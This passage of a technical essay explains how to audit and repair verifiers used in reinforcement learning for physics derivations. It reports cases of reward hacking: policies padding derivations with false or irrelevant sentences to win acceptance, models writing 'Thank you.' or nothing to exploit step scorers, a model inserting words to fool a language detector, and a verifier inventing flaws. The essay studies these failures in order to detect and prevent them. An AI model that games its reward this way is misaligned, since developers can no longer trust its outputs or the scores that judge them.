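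Yue and Vance did not establish the effect in open-ended writing either. They had two untrained models answer 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories. The verifiers' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in any category, so they trained no models on that task. In physics, the four-version audit described earlier would show whether a verifier's rejections cluster on particular shortcuts.

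The arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues are closer in one respect, because the policy had to find another way to answer. In an extreme case, their verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

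This suggests two ways an auditor of physics training could be misled. The verifier's false-alarm rate started near 100% and fell quickly, although the verifier hadn't changed, so a falling rate during training may mean only that the policy has stopped writing what the verifier rejects. A policy could also do what the OLMo model did and keep truncating series in a form that the verifier doesn't recognize. An auditor who counted uses of the words "perturbation theory" would then wrongly conclude that the policy had abandoned the method.

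### Counting methods before and after training

The check needs new problems for each shortcut, where the shortcut is valid and at least one other method also works. The original and trained models each write several derivations per problem, and someone labels the method used in each.

As the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts, training can narrow a model's methods even when every verdict is correct, so a fall in the count doesn't by itself show that the verifier is at fault. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, studied this narrowing on problems with many correct solutions, using a program to check each solution and identify its type. In 14 of 15 comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter model, two correct solutions to the same problem were less likely to differ in type after training. The model solved 73 of the 128 Python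 problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward. They attribute the narrowing to feedback, since a solution type that is slightly more likely at the start appears in more samples and so receives more reinforcement.

The developer therefore also needs a control run with the same starting model, problems and number of training steps. Its verifier should check only the final result, then flip some verdicts at random so that it rejects correct derivations and accepts wrong ones at the rates measured for the proof-trained verifier. The control could build on the reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026), which was used to train models to write programs that solve partial differential equations. That reward runs each program and compares the computed solution with a hidden reference, whatever numerical method the program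 uses. For derivations, a developer could evaluate the final formula at several parameter values.

The control should draw new random rejections for each derivation. Yue and Vance tried a fixed random list, which happened to include eight of the twelve former-state answers and about two thirds of the other capitals Llama could name. Llama then refused 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones. A fixed list can by chance produce a structured false alarm, especially for a method that is rare in the training problems.

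Labels should describe what a derivation does, such as "keeps finitely many terms of an expansion in g", and the labeler shouldn't know which model wrote it. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model from the same family to group solutions by strategy, ignoring notation and wording. This would make a large count practical, but physicists should check a sample. People don't always agree on such labels either. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), 17 annotators judged whether pairs of correct mathematics solutions used the same approach. Each of the 80 pairs received two independent labels, which agreed 80% of the time. A fixed list of shortcuts should make the task easier.

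The list of standard methods should come from physicists, not from the model's own derivations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that each of four models, despite strong accuracy on mathematics problems, produced fewer distinct valid strategies than a set of human solutions contained. If the model never used a method before training, the before-and-after count can't show that training removed it, but the developer should still know that the method is missing.

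A single measure of diversity is not enough. d'Aliberti and colleagues use the chance that two correct solutions are of different types:

$$D = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where q_c is the share of correct solutions that belong to type c. This separates diversity from accuracy, but it can miss a complete change of method. If a policy moves from 89% truncated series and 11% numerical integration to the reverse, D is 0.20 both times.

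The table below uses invented numbers to show what a count might look like. For each shortcut, every model writes four derivations for each of 50 problems, or 200 in total. For the last two columns, the model receives the first line of the shortcut and must finish the derivation.

| Shortcut | Uses it before training | Uses it after random rejections | Uses it after the proof-trained verifier | Finishes it correctly before training | Finishes it correctly after the proof-trained verifier |
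|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated series | 140 | 118 | 22 | 156 | 151 |
| Saddle-point estimate | 120 | 104 | 98 | 150 | 149 |
| Exchanged integrals | 90 | 76 | 31 | 148 | 58 |

After training against the proof-trained verifier, the policy uses truncated series in 118 fewer derivations, compared with 22 fewer in the control run. The difference of 96 is evidence that the verifier's pattern of rejections has driven the policy away from the method. For the saddle-point estimate, the two trained models differ by only 6 derivations. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 if all 200 derivations were independent, and larger gaps are more likely because four attempts at the same problem are not independent. The saddle-point result is therefore not evidence of an effect from the verifier. Overall accuracy might not reveal the move away from truncated series if the policy's new methods worked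 as often as the old ones.

Three to five runs of each kind would show whether the gap between the verifiers is larger than the variation between runs. One of each isn't enough, given how much single runs varied for Yue and Vance. If more runs cost too much, the developer can at least count the verifier's rejections by shortcut before training. In Yue and Vance's experiments, such a count gave a rough ranking of the categories that Llama would refuse at the strictest setting (a rank correlation of 0.65), but it was almost useless at the key-matched setting (0.14).

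### Telling avoidance from loss

A policy that stops using a method may still be able to use it. Yue and Vance tested this by preventing the trained models from writing "I don't know" or similar phrases. Llama then correctly named 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused to give, and Qwen2.5 named 90%. Training had changed whether the models answered, but they still had most of the knowledge.

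Sometimes the ability does disappear. On another dataset, the answer key itself marked 37–39% of correct answers wrong, across all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen2.5 runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those models were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model. The penalty for drifting from the original model probably also protects knowledge. The trained models' answers to new questions differed from the original model's 8–17% of the time with the penalty and 22–94% of the time without it.

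Developers can test whether a model is still able to use a method it has abandoned by supplying the first step and letting the model continue. This test transfers better to physics than blocking a phrase does, because a derivation contains no single phrase that a developer could block to bring back perturbation theory. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested 28 openings (a first number and operation) that an earlier version of the model had used but that never appeared in 320 samples per problem from the final version. When given these openings, the final version completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier version. Asking the model to use a different method only raised the share of all possible solutions it found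 from 11.1% to 12.5%.

So sampling more derivations can't show whether the model has lost a method. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports problems that a model could solve before training but not in 256 attempts afterwards. The model may really have lost the ability to solve them, but Zhou and Li's 28 openings would also have looked lost by that standard.

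For physics, the developer should first name the missing method ("use perturbation theory in λ"), and then supply its opening line, such as E = E₀ + λE₁ + λ²E₂ + …. The original model should receive the same prompts, because an opening line is also a hint. Only correct derivations that stay with the method should count, since the policy may switch back to the one it now uses more often. In the invented table, the trained model finishes 151 truncated series correctly, compared with 156 before training, so it can still use the method but does so less often unprompted. For exchanged integrals it finishes 58 instead of 148, which indicates a real loss of ability.

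Long derivations are a harder test than the number game, where little work remains after the first calculation. But when Zhou and Li gave larger models first calculations that they no longer chose on two mathematics benchmarks, the models still reached valid solutions 85% and 71% of the time. Someone who uses the model without such help still won't see the methods it avoids, even if it could complete them.

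### When dropping a shortcut is an improvement

A policy should stop using a shortcut when the conditions that make the shortcut valid don't hold. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) found that models had limited ability to choose suitable approximations and recognize where a formula applies. Models have improved since then, but GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly misused a center-of-mass argument, so the problem remains.

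The method count should therefore include the misapplied versions from the audit. In the double-well example, a good policy uses the single-peak estimate when the problem confines the particle to one well, but not when the particle can occupy both wells. If training reduces use of the estimate only in the second case, the policy has learned when the estimate works. If use falls equally in both cases, the policy has learned to avoid the estimate, even though its accuracy on the misapplied problems may have improved.

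Dropping a valid shortcut can also be harmless or useful. Zhou and Li describe a school problem about cookies that a model sometimes solved by working backward from the final number. After training, it stopped doing this and usually set up an equation, which worked just as well. In physics, when an exact solution is as short as the truncated series, it is the better derivation because it doesn't need a small coupling.

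Textbook problems can make a replacement method look better than it is. At g = 0.1, numerical integration gives a more accurate value for the integral I(g) than the truncated series does, but it doesn't give a formula that shows how the result depends on g. Many quantum field theories have no practical exact calculation. The held-out set should therefore include some problems where the shortcut is the only workable method. A developer should treat a drop in accuracy on those problems as harm, even if average accuracy over all problems has risen.

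## Checking whether the model pads its derivations

A policy can also respond to a strict verifier by keeping its method and writing more. Some additions improve the derivation, such as writing "for small g" next to a result that holds only in that case. Others are *padding*, text that raises the verifier's score without making the derivation more correct or easier to check. No published experiment appears to show directly that false alarms on physics shortcuts lead a model to pad, but a simple calculation about the reward and several training runs on medical, scientific and mathematical questions give reasons to look for it.

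### What one added sentence can earn

Suppose again that a shortcut gives a correct derivation 80% of the time and that the verifier rejects 40% of the correct ones. Now suppose that one added sentence cuts this false-alarm rate to 10%. The average reward goes from

$$0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$$

although the physics hasn't changed. The long method in the earlier example earned 0.52. Without the sentence, training favours the long method, and with it, training favours the shortcut.

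GRPO can train the policy to include the sentence even when the policy has nothing else to learn. Suppose the policy writes eight correct derivations of the same result, four with the sentence and four without. The verifier accepts all four with the sentence and two of the four without it. Each accepted derivation gets an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. The advantages sum to +2.31 for the derivations with the sentence and −2.31 for those without. A perfect verifier would have given all eight the same reward, so the group would have produced no update.

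Whether padding does harm depends on what the added sentence says. Take the series for I(g) at g = 0.1, truncated after order 4. A policy could add that the error is below the first omitted term, 0.0012, which is true and spares the reader a calculation. It could instead add that the series converges uniformly. The series actually diverges, but the false sentence may satisfy a verifier that checks for a claim about convergence. If both sentences cut the false-alarm rate to 10%, both earn a reward of 0.72, so the reward doesn't favor the true one.

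The false sentence may even be easier to learn, because it needs no calculation and can be added to any expansion, while the true one has to match the problem. The first omitted term bounds the error for I(g), but not for every series. For example, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 2, so stopping after 0.25 leaves an error of 0.25, twice the first omitted term. A policy that learned the true sentence on one problem could therefore make it false by copying it to another.

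A verifier can remove the incentive to pad without catching every false claim. If it recognizes the convergence claim as false with probability c and then rejects the derivation, the padded version earns 0.72(1 − c). This is less than the bare derivation's 0.48 when c is above one third. Below that threshold, the model still earns more by including the false claim.

### Longer answers to medical and science questions

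The most detailed evidence that models learn to write more to satisfy a verifier comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. A verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Two runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and two used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the same answers, but its judgments were not used in training.

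Answers became longer in all four runs. The table also gives the share of newly earned credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Run | Growth in answer length | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | 39% early in training, 65% late |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | 63% early, 75% late |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | 15–21% throughout |
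| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | 19–28% throughout |

In the medical run with the better verifier, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers also made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Among answers to the same question, those that included more of what the rubric asked for tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was close to zero. This suggests that the model made more errors because it made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

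Mahmoud and colleagues trace this growth partly to the rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, meeting 26% of them before training and 60% afterward, while its score on the criteria for correctness went from 36% to 39%. The model can add a disclaimer without working anything out, just as it can add a stock sentence about convergence to a derivation.

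On 432 medical questions where judges who saw the rubric and judges who didn't both had a clear preference, those with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer 373 times, and those without it did so 77 times. The judges without the rubric rated the trained model as more complete but less accurate, and their conciseness score for it fell from 5.7 to 2.8 out of 7.

But false alarms did not cause most of this. Measured against the panel, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 19.8% of its verdicts on science questions and withheld deserved credit in only 4.4%. Answers also lengthened more under the weaker verifier, so the experiment is no evidence that a stricter verifier makes a model write more. Each configuration had only one training run, and the link between length and errors is a correlation. The panel consists of models, although its verdicts agreed with human experts about as well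 as experts agree with each other.

The kinds of mistake matter more for physics than their number. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 21% of them, the verifier accepted text on the right topic without checking for the specific claim. In another 17%, the main claim was there but the required reason or qualification was missing. The mix was nearly the same for both verifiers, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such mistakes. A proof-trained verifier that is too strict to accept an unexplained truncation, but accepts any remark about convergence without checking what it says, would be making the first of these mistakes.

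### Longer reasoning and longer proofs

A proof grader is closer to the verifier a physics developer might use. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. GPT-OSS-20B graded each proof from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme and was instructed to credit an intermediate claim only if the proof justified it. When they trained the original model this way, its output became noticeably longer and its scores rose on two proof benchmarks.

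The output includes the model's hidden reasoning, the long working it writes before its final answer, so its growth may not be padding. The finished model uses about 94,000 tokens per problem on one benchmark, while a proof that Qu and colleagues print in full takes up about two pages. Almost all of the output must therefore be hidden reasoning. Qu and colleagues don't report whether the final proofs grew, or by how much the total output did.

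A verifier that reads only the final text can't reward a sentence in the hidden reasoning. Longer hidden reasoning may mean that the model tries more approaches or checks its algebra, which takes computing time but doesn't give the reader more text. Hidden reasoning also grows without a proof grader. Qu and colleagues compare the growth to that of DeepSeek-R1, whose training on mathematics used checks of the final answer. An auditor should therefore measure the length of the final derivation separately and not treat growth in the hidden reasoning as evidence of padding.

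Output can also get shorter under the same kind of grader. In another version, Qu and colleagues first trained their model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The model then often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, repeating itself or meandering, especially when it failed to find a proof. Reinforcement learning shortened the output and raised the score on one benchmark from 33% to 45%. This training also split long attempts into shorter rounds, which sped up the drop in length. So whether output grew or shrank depended on the starting model as well as the grader.

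Qu and colleagues also had an experienced evaluator read a sample of the finished model's proofs, partly to look for attempts to exploit the grader. The evaluator found no clear evidence of such attempts. This is reassuring, but the evaluator's judgments were compared with those of Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the benchmarks, not with those of GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the reward.

### When the scoring rule favours shorter derivations

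Whether a PRM pushes a model to write longer or shorter derivations depends largely on the rule that combines the step scores. Suppose a PRM scores every step of a ten-step derivation 0.95 except the third, a valid truncation that it scores 0.1. The policy then adds five trivial steps before the truncation, such as restating the problem and defining symbols, and each also scores 0.95.

| How the step scores combine | Ten steps | With five trivial steps added |
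|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.65 | 13.40 |
| Product | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Position of the first error, divided by the number of steps plus one | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Summing the step scores rewards any harmless step. The rule based on the first error, which Jaiswal and colleagues used for physics, rewards harmless steps only if they come before the disputed one. If the policy put the same five steps after the truncation, its reward would fall from 0.27 to 0.19, so a policy trained with this rule could learn to open with a long preamble. Multiplying the scores slightly lowers the reward for each extra step, and if the reward is the lowest score, an extra step can never raise it.

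Rules that punish extra steps can also fail, because the PRM has little to reject in a nearly empty derivation. Cheng and colleagues, who used the lowest step score as the reward, found that models trained with the PRM alone eventually wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Their PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect that no solution follows. In the run they describe, this began at training step 270, and the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

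In another variant, the model put its whole solution into one step. This happened because Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline, an average score, from the reward once for every step. If the baseline is 0.05 and two solutions each have step scores that add up to 0.4, a ten-step solution ends up at −0.1 and a one-step solution at 0.35. The model learned to avoid step breaks, which left the PRM with no separate steps to score. Subtracting the baseline for each token instead removed the benefit of using fewer steps.

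The choice of PRM also matters, even when the scoring rule stays the same. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs on the same solutions to mathematics problems. One learned from human labels, and the other from a language model's probabilities that each step was correct. They used each as a reward with Cheng and colleagues' scoring rule. With the human-labeled PRM as the only reward, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and after several hundred for a smaller one. With the other PRM, both models finished training without signs of exploitation. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit both PRMs, so training a PRM without human labels doesn't reliably prevent exploitation.

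Because of these collapses, an auditor of physics derivations should look for missing text as well as extra text. Empty answers are hard to overlook, but it is easier to miss a model merging its truncation, algebra and result into a single paragraph. The model may have learned to do this because the verifier gives one score per paragraph.

### The case for asking for more justification

A developer might reply that strict grading is meant to produce added justification. QED-Nano gives good support for this. One problem asked for all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. The original model tried linear functions and found the right answer, but never properly proved that there were no others, and the evaluator gave it 1 point out of 7. The trained model used its extra text to derive the linear form step by step, which the proof required, and got 7. The evaluator thought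 the algebra was perhaps expanded too fully, but found the proof easy to verify as a result. It found the terse proofs of Nomos-1, another proof-writing model, elegant but harder to check for hidden mistakes.

Physics derivations can benefit in the same way, for example when a verifier requires the condition "for small g" in a problem that leaves g as a symbol. It is also useful for a policy to learn to write out an error estimate, even if a physicist would have accepted the result without one.

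This defense assumes that the verifier checks what the policy adds. If it only detects that something was added, strict grading produces the appearance of justification rather than actual justification. Qu and colleagues report what looks like an example. They let their model revise its answers in a loop DeepSeek designed for proofs, in which the model grades its own solutions for rigor and improves the best ones. On olympiad problems with a checkable final answer, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. They explain that the loop rejects solutions that skip details or make reasonable simplifying assumptions, and replaces them with solutions that "appear more rigorous" but can be less accurate.

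That is close to the worry about physics, where most of the method consists of making reasonable simplifying assumptions. But the loop involved no further training, and the explanation is the researchers' own. The same loop raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%, so demanding rigor can help one model and hurt another.

### Three tests for an added sentence

An auditor can separate useful justification from padding by asking whether a sentence is true, whether it bears on the validity condition of the step it supports, and whether removing it changes the verifier's verdict without changing an expert's judgment. Suppose a problem asks for I(0.1) to within 1%, and the policy sums the series through order 4. The table applies these questions to four sentences the policy might add, plus one for a version of the problem that leaves g as a symbol. In each case, assume that the verifier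 accepts the derivation only if it includes the sentence.

| Added sentence | True? | Bears on the truncation? | If removed, a physicist's judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The error is below the first omitted term, 0.0012." | Yes | Yes | Stays the same | Useful |
| "The series converges uniformly." | No | No, truncation doesn't require convergence | Improves, since an error is gone | Padding |
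| "The expansion of 1/(1 + gt) converges uniformly for t from 0 to 5." | Yes | No, the integral runs to infinity | Stays the same | Padding |
| "Perturbation theory is a standard method." | Yes | No | Stays the same | Padding |
| "This holds for small g." (g left as a symbol) | Yes | Yes | Worsens, since the condition is missing | Useful |

If the verifier rejects a derivation once a sentence is removed, that does not by itself show the sentence was padding. At g = 0.1, for example, a physicist accepts the derivation with or without the error bound, so the verifier is wrong to reject the shorter version. The bound is true and relevant, and adding it was not a fault in the policy. A sentence is padding if it changes the verifier's verdict from reject to accept, gives a physicist no better reason to accept the step, and is either false or irrelevant.

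The sentence about t between 0 and 5 is the hardest to catch, because checking each claim for truth would not expose it. Its mathematics is correct, since gt stays at or below 0.5 in that range, and it resembles the proof that a strict verifier requires. But it doesn't mention that the trouble with the expansion begins at t = 10.

Relevance also depends on the numbers. At g = 1, the first omitted term is 120, so the same true statement about the error shows that the truncation fails. A verifier that accepts the derivation at g = 1 because it contains this statement has matched the wording without checking the size of the error. To be useful, the statement must give the bound and compare it with the accuracy the problem requires.

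To run the removal test, the auditor takes correct derivations from the trained model, deletes one justifying sentence from each and submits both versions to the verifier. No later step should refer to the deleted sentence. Some verifiers may respond to length itself, so the auditor should also test a version that replaces the sentence with a neutral one of similar length. Physicists then judge the versions under the same blind conditions as in the four-version audit.

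An effect as large as the one in the reward calculation would be easy to detect. If the sentence cuts the false-alarm rate from 40% to 10% and the verdicts are independent, then out of 50 pairs the verifier should reject only the version without the sentence in about 18 pairs and only the version with it in about 3. If the sentence made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. This test measures what the verifier rewards, but the sentence may have been common before training. To show that training taught the policy to pad, the developer also has to count such sentences in derivations from the original model and from the control run with random rejections.

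Automatic filters are a poor substitute for reading the sentences. A length filter would have penalized QED-Nano's fully expanded algebra, which the evaluator found helpful. Repetition is easier to define, but filtering for it did little good in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In one of their runs, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five steps. They tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure didn't detect.

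The auditor should also insert the suspicious sentences into wrong derivations, such as the sum through order 4 at g = 1. If adding "the series converges uniformly" makes the verifier accept that result, the sentence hides real errors as well as preventing false alarms, and the policy can earn reward by truncating the series where the method fails.

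## Repairing the verifier or the reward

A developer whose audit finds false alarms on physics shortcuts can change the verifier or base more of the reward on something else. The repairs range from a new prompt, which takes an afternoon, to machine-checked derivations, which can take months. It makes sense to try the quickest repairs first and rerun the four-version test set after each. Majority votes and statistical corrections of the reward are of limited use here. Majority votes fail when the judges make the same mistake, and statistical corrections work best with a separate false-alarm rate for each shortcut. No one appears to have tested any repair on a proof-trained verifier that rejects valid physics, so the evidence comes from mathematics, multiple-choice questions and physics training that checks only answers.

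### A physics rubric

The cheapest repair is to rewrite the verifier's instructions so that a shortcut passes on its validity condition and an independent check instead of a proof. For a truncated series, the rubric item might read:

> The derivation keeps finitely many terms of an expansion. Do not require a proof that the series converges. Accept the step if the first omitted term is smaller than the accuracy the problem requires, no term of a kept order is missing, and your own numerical calculation at the problem's parameter value agrees with the result. If any of these conditions fails, reject the step and give the numbers. If you cannot calculate the quantity numerically, compare the result with a solvable case or a second method. If that is impossible too, answer "undecided". If the problem leaves the parameter as a symbol, run the checks at a small value and require the derivation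 to state that the result holds only for small values.

If the required accuracy is 1%, the earlier series for I(g), summed through order 4, passes at g = 0.1 because the first omitted term is 0.13% of the result and numerical integration gives 0.9156, compared with 0.9164 from the derivation. At g = 0.2, every truncation fails the item because the smallest term is more than 4% of the true value. This is the correct outcome, since even the best truncation is off by about 2%.

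The item requires a numerical calculation because the other usual checks are too weak for this step. I(g) is dimensionless, so any sum passes a dimensional check. Every truncated sum also passes the limiting-case check, because it gives the correct value of 1 at g = 0, even the sum that gives 20 at g = 1. These checks do catch other mistakes, such as a dropped factor of length.

The verifier also has to run the check itself, because if the rubric gives credit for reporting a check, the policy can earn it by adding "numerical integration confirms this result" without running one. If the verifier can't decide whether a derivation is valid, the training code should drop that derivation from the group rather than give it half marks, which can still count against it under GRPO.

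Instructions can greatly change a verifier's behavior. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label solutions in 14 subjects. The model's prompt included the reference answer and definitions of good and bad steps. In a sample of 30 solutions that the model had marked fully correct, human reviewers agreed with 83% of the verdicts. Without the definitions and the answer, agreement on the same solutions fell to 7%, while agreement on solutions marked as flawed fell only from 70% to 62%. The model had apparently started to find fault with nearly everything. But Zeng and colleagues removed both aids at once, so the reference answer, which a rubric can't supply, may have mattered more than the definitions.

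Their definitions would also need editing for physics. A step is bad if confirming it takes "extensive effort", such as a detailed calculation or an obscure reference, and many valid expansions would fail on those grounds.

A new rubric takes a few days of a physicist's time, plus computing time for the numerical checks. It may not be enough for a verifier trained on thousands of graded proofs, which could keep applying the old standard whatever the prompt contains. If the verifier still rejects the bare version in the test set under the new rubric, the next step is retraining.

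### Training the verifier on other subjects

Zeng and colleagues trained their PRM, also called VersaPRM, on such labels by fine-tuning a mathematics PRM on about 84,000 solutions to questions from all 14 subjects. To test it, they had a small Llama model write 16 solutions to each question and chose the answer by a weighted vote, with each solution weighted by its lowest step score.

| Method | Physics | Mathematics | Law |
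|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 58.5% | 62.4% | 35.9% |
| Five mathematics-only PRMs | 60.8–61.9% | 64.1–67.2% | 35.7–37.2% |
| VersaPRM | 64.9% | 68.9% | 43.9% |

The mathematics-only PRMs helped on physics more than they did on law. VersaPRM added another three percentage points on physics, or four or five of the 150 questions. This gain seems to come from the variety of subjects in its training data, since a PRM trained on a random sample from all subjects did better than one trained on an equal amount of the mathematics data, even on mathematics questions.

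A process reward model (PRM) can improve weighted voting without raising fewer false alarms. Suppose 10 of 16 solutions reach the right answer with a shortcut, and the PRM wrongly gives each a weight of 0.1. Three more reach it by a long method and get 0.9 each, and three wrong solutions get 0.3 each. The right answer still wins the vote, with a total weight of 3.7 against at most 0.9 for any wrong answer. If the same scores were rewards in GRPO, all ten shortcut solutions would fall below the group's mean of 0.29, and the update would make them less likely. Zeng and colleagues list the use of VersaPRM in reinforcement learning as an open question.

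There is also direct evidence that training on many subjects doesn't cure strictness. Jia and colleagues' PRM was trained on the VersaPRM project's multi-subject labels, yet it accepted only 36.4% of correct solutions. Zeng and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the solutions in the VersaPRM dataset have a wrong label.

A developer would probably do better with targeted examples, in which valid shortcuts are labeled valid and misapplied ones are labeled invalid. Kong and colleagues got their verifier to accept far more valid proofs by adding repaired proofs to its training data. The misapplied examples are just as important, because a verifier trained only on valid truncations could learn to accept any truncation. The audit's test set has to stay out of the training data.

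### Checking the verifier's objections

If the verifier writes out its objections, a second model can review them. Shao and colleagues added such a review because their verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a flaw. Mathematical experts rated the verifier's critiques, and the second model, called the meta-verifier, learned from those ratings to judge whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier predicted the experts' scores for the proofs no more accurately than before.

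This kind of review can catch an objection that rests on a calculation error, like the wrong "corrected" values in MedPhysBench, if the second model redoes the calculation. But it can't catch excess rigor when both models use the same rubric. For example, the verifier might raise the usual convergence objection to the series for I(g). The objection is true, and it justifies a lower score under a rubric that deducts marks for any step without a clear justification. The meta-verifier would therefore approve it, and the verifier would get a higher reward for raising it.

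The problem gets worse if the objections become training labels. In their last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues labeled new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and a reviewer checked the analyses. The proof received the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided the reviewer confirmed enough analyses with that score. Suppose the verifier raises the convergence objection in one analysis out of five, the reviewer always confirms it, and two confirmed analyses are enough. With 16 analyses per derivation, the objection then determines the label 86% of the time. The next verifier learns from those labels and will probably raise the objection more often. Shao and colleagues report that their automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but the experts graded proofs by the same standard as the verifier.

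For physics, the second model needs to check whether the flaw changes the result by more than the error the problem allows. At g = 0.1 it doesn't, so the model should dismiss the objection. At g = 1 the truncated sum is badly wrong, so the same objection should stand. The review takes at least one more model call per objection, and it lets real errors through if the second model dismisses objections too easily.

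### Rewarding only the final answer

A developer can also avoid the question of rigor by rewarding answers instead of reasoning. In *P1-VL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 8,033 physics problems to train two models that read text and diagrams. The reward was the share of sub-answers that matched the reference. They had a language model as a second judge of the answers, but used only a rule-based checker during training to limit reward hacking. The larger model's average score on 13 recent physics olympiad exams rose from 33.9 to 39.3, out of a possible 52.9.

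This reward does not apply a proof standard, so a truncated series passes if its answer is accurate enough. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) allows an error of 1%, and the simulator-based training allows 5%. The tolerance should match the accuracy each problem requires.

The usual limits of outcome rewards still apply. Luo and colleagues had to remove proof problems from their data, and wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer still earns the reward. The olympiad scores can't show how often that happened, because the grading gave full credit for a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning.

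*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* measured how much such reasoning can hurt training. For each generated question, the researchers removed one part of the simulated system or glued two parts together, then ran the simulation again. If the answer stayed the same, they discarded the question, because a model could get it right while ignoring some of the physics. This filter removed about 15% of the questions. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 5.7% on olympiad mechanics problems before training, 7.1% after training without the filter and 13.2% after training with it. The comparison covers only one small model and 77 test problems, but it is the most direct evidence that missed errors hurt physics training.

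The same filter would discard some questions on which an approximation is legitimate. If a wedge is a thousand times heavier than the block sliding down it, a physicist would treat the wedge as fixed, because doing so hardly changes the answer. The filter doesn't penalize that approximation, but the policy gets no practice in using it. A developer who wants the model to use shortcuts well should add back some questions like this.

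### Adding physics checks to the answer reward

Yang compared an answer-only reward with one that also gave partial credit for answer format, consistent dimensions, well-formed expressions and conservation laws. The scores below are percentages, measured after the same number of training steps.

| Test set | Before training | Answer only | Answer plus physics terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX-1k (multiple choice) | 73.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
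| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

The two rewards did equally well on multiple-choice questions, but the extra terms lowered scores by 5 to 9 points on three of the four open-ended sets.

Yang's explanation is that partial credit matters only when it changes the order of solutions within a group, and that this happens mostly among wrong answers. GRPO makes the effect surprisingly large. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong and one gets a bonus of 0.1 for consistent dimensions, dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives that solution an advantage of +2.65. A single correct solution among seven wrong ones would get exactly the same. (Yang's training method normalizes rewards in the same way.)

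Yang ran the version with extra terms only once and did not test the terms separately, so dimensional checks alone might be harmless. Scores also vary a lot between single runs. On PhysReason, the answer-only run in the table scored about 11 points below two other answer-only runs. That variation does not explain the gap on PhysReason, though, because the table shows the weakest of the three.

A safer design uses physics checks only as conditions for the reward. A derivation earns the reward only if its answer is right, its dimensions are consistent, and it violates no conservation law. A group in which every answer is wrong then produces no update. The checks can still reject correct derivations, so they need an audit like any other verifier.

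Yang reports that the policy still got graduate-level perturbation theory problems wrong after answer-only training. An answer check gives the policy nothing to learn from on problems it never solves.

### Step scores when every answer is wrong

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a PRM only on those problems. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answers alone determine the update, as in ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, PRM scores take over. The method credits each step with the traditional sum of its own and later scores, then compares this sum with the average over all steps in the group:

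$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

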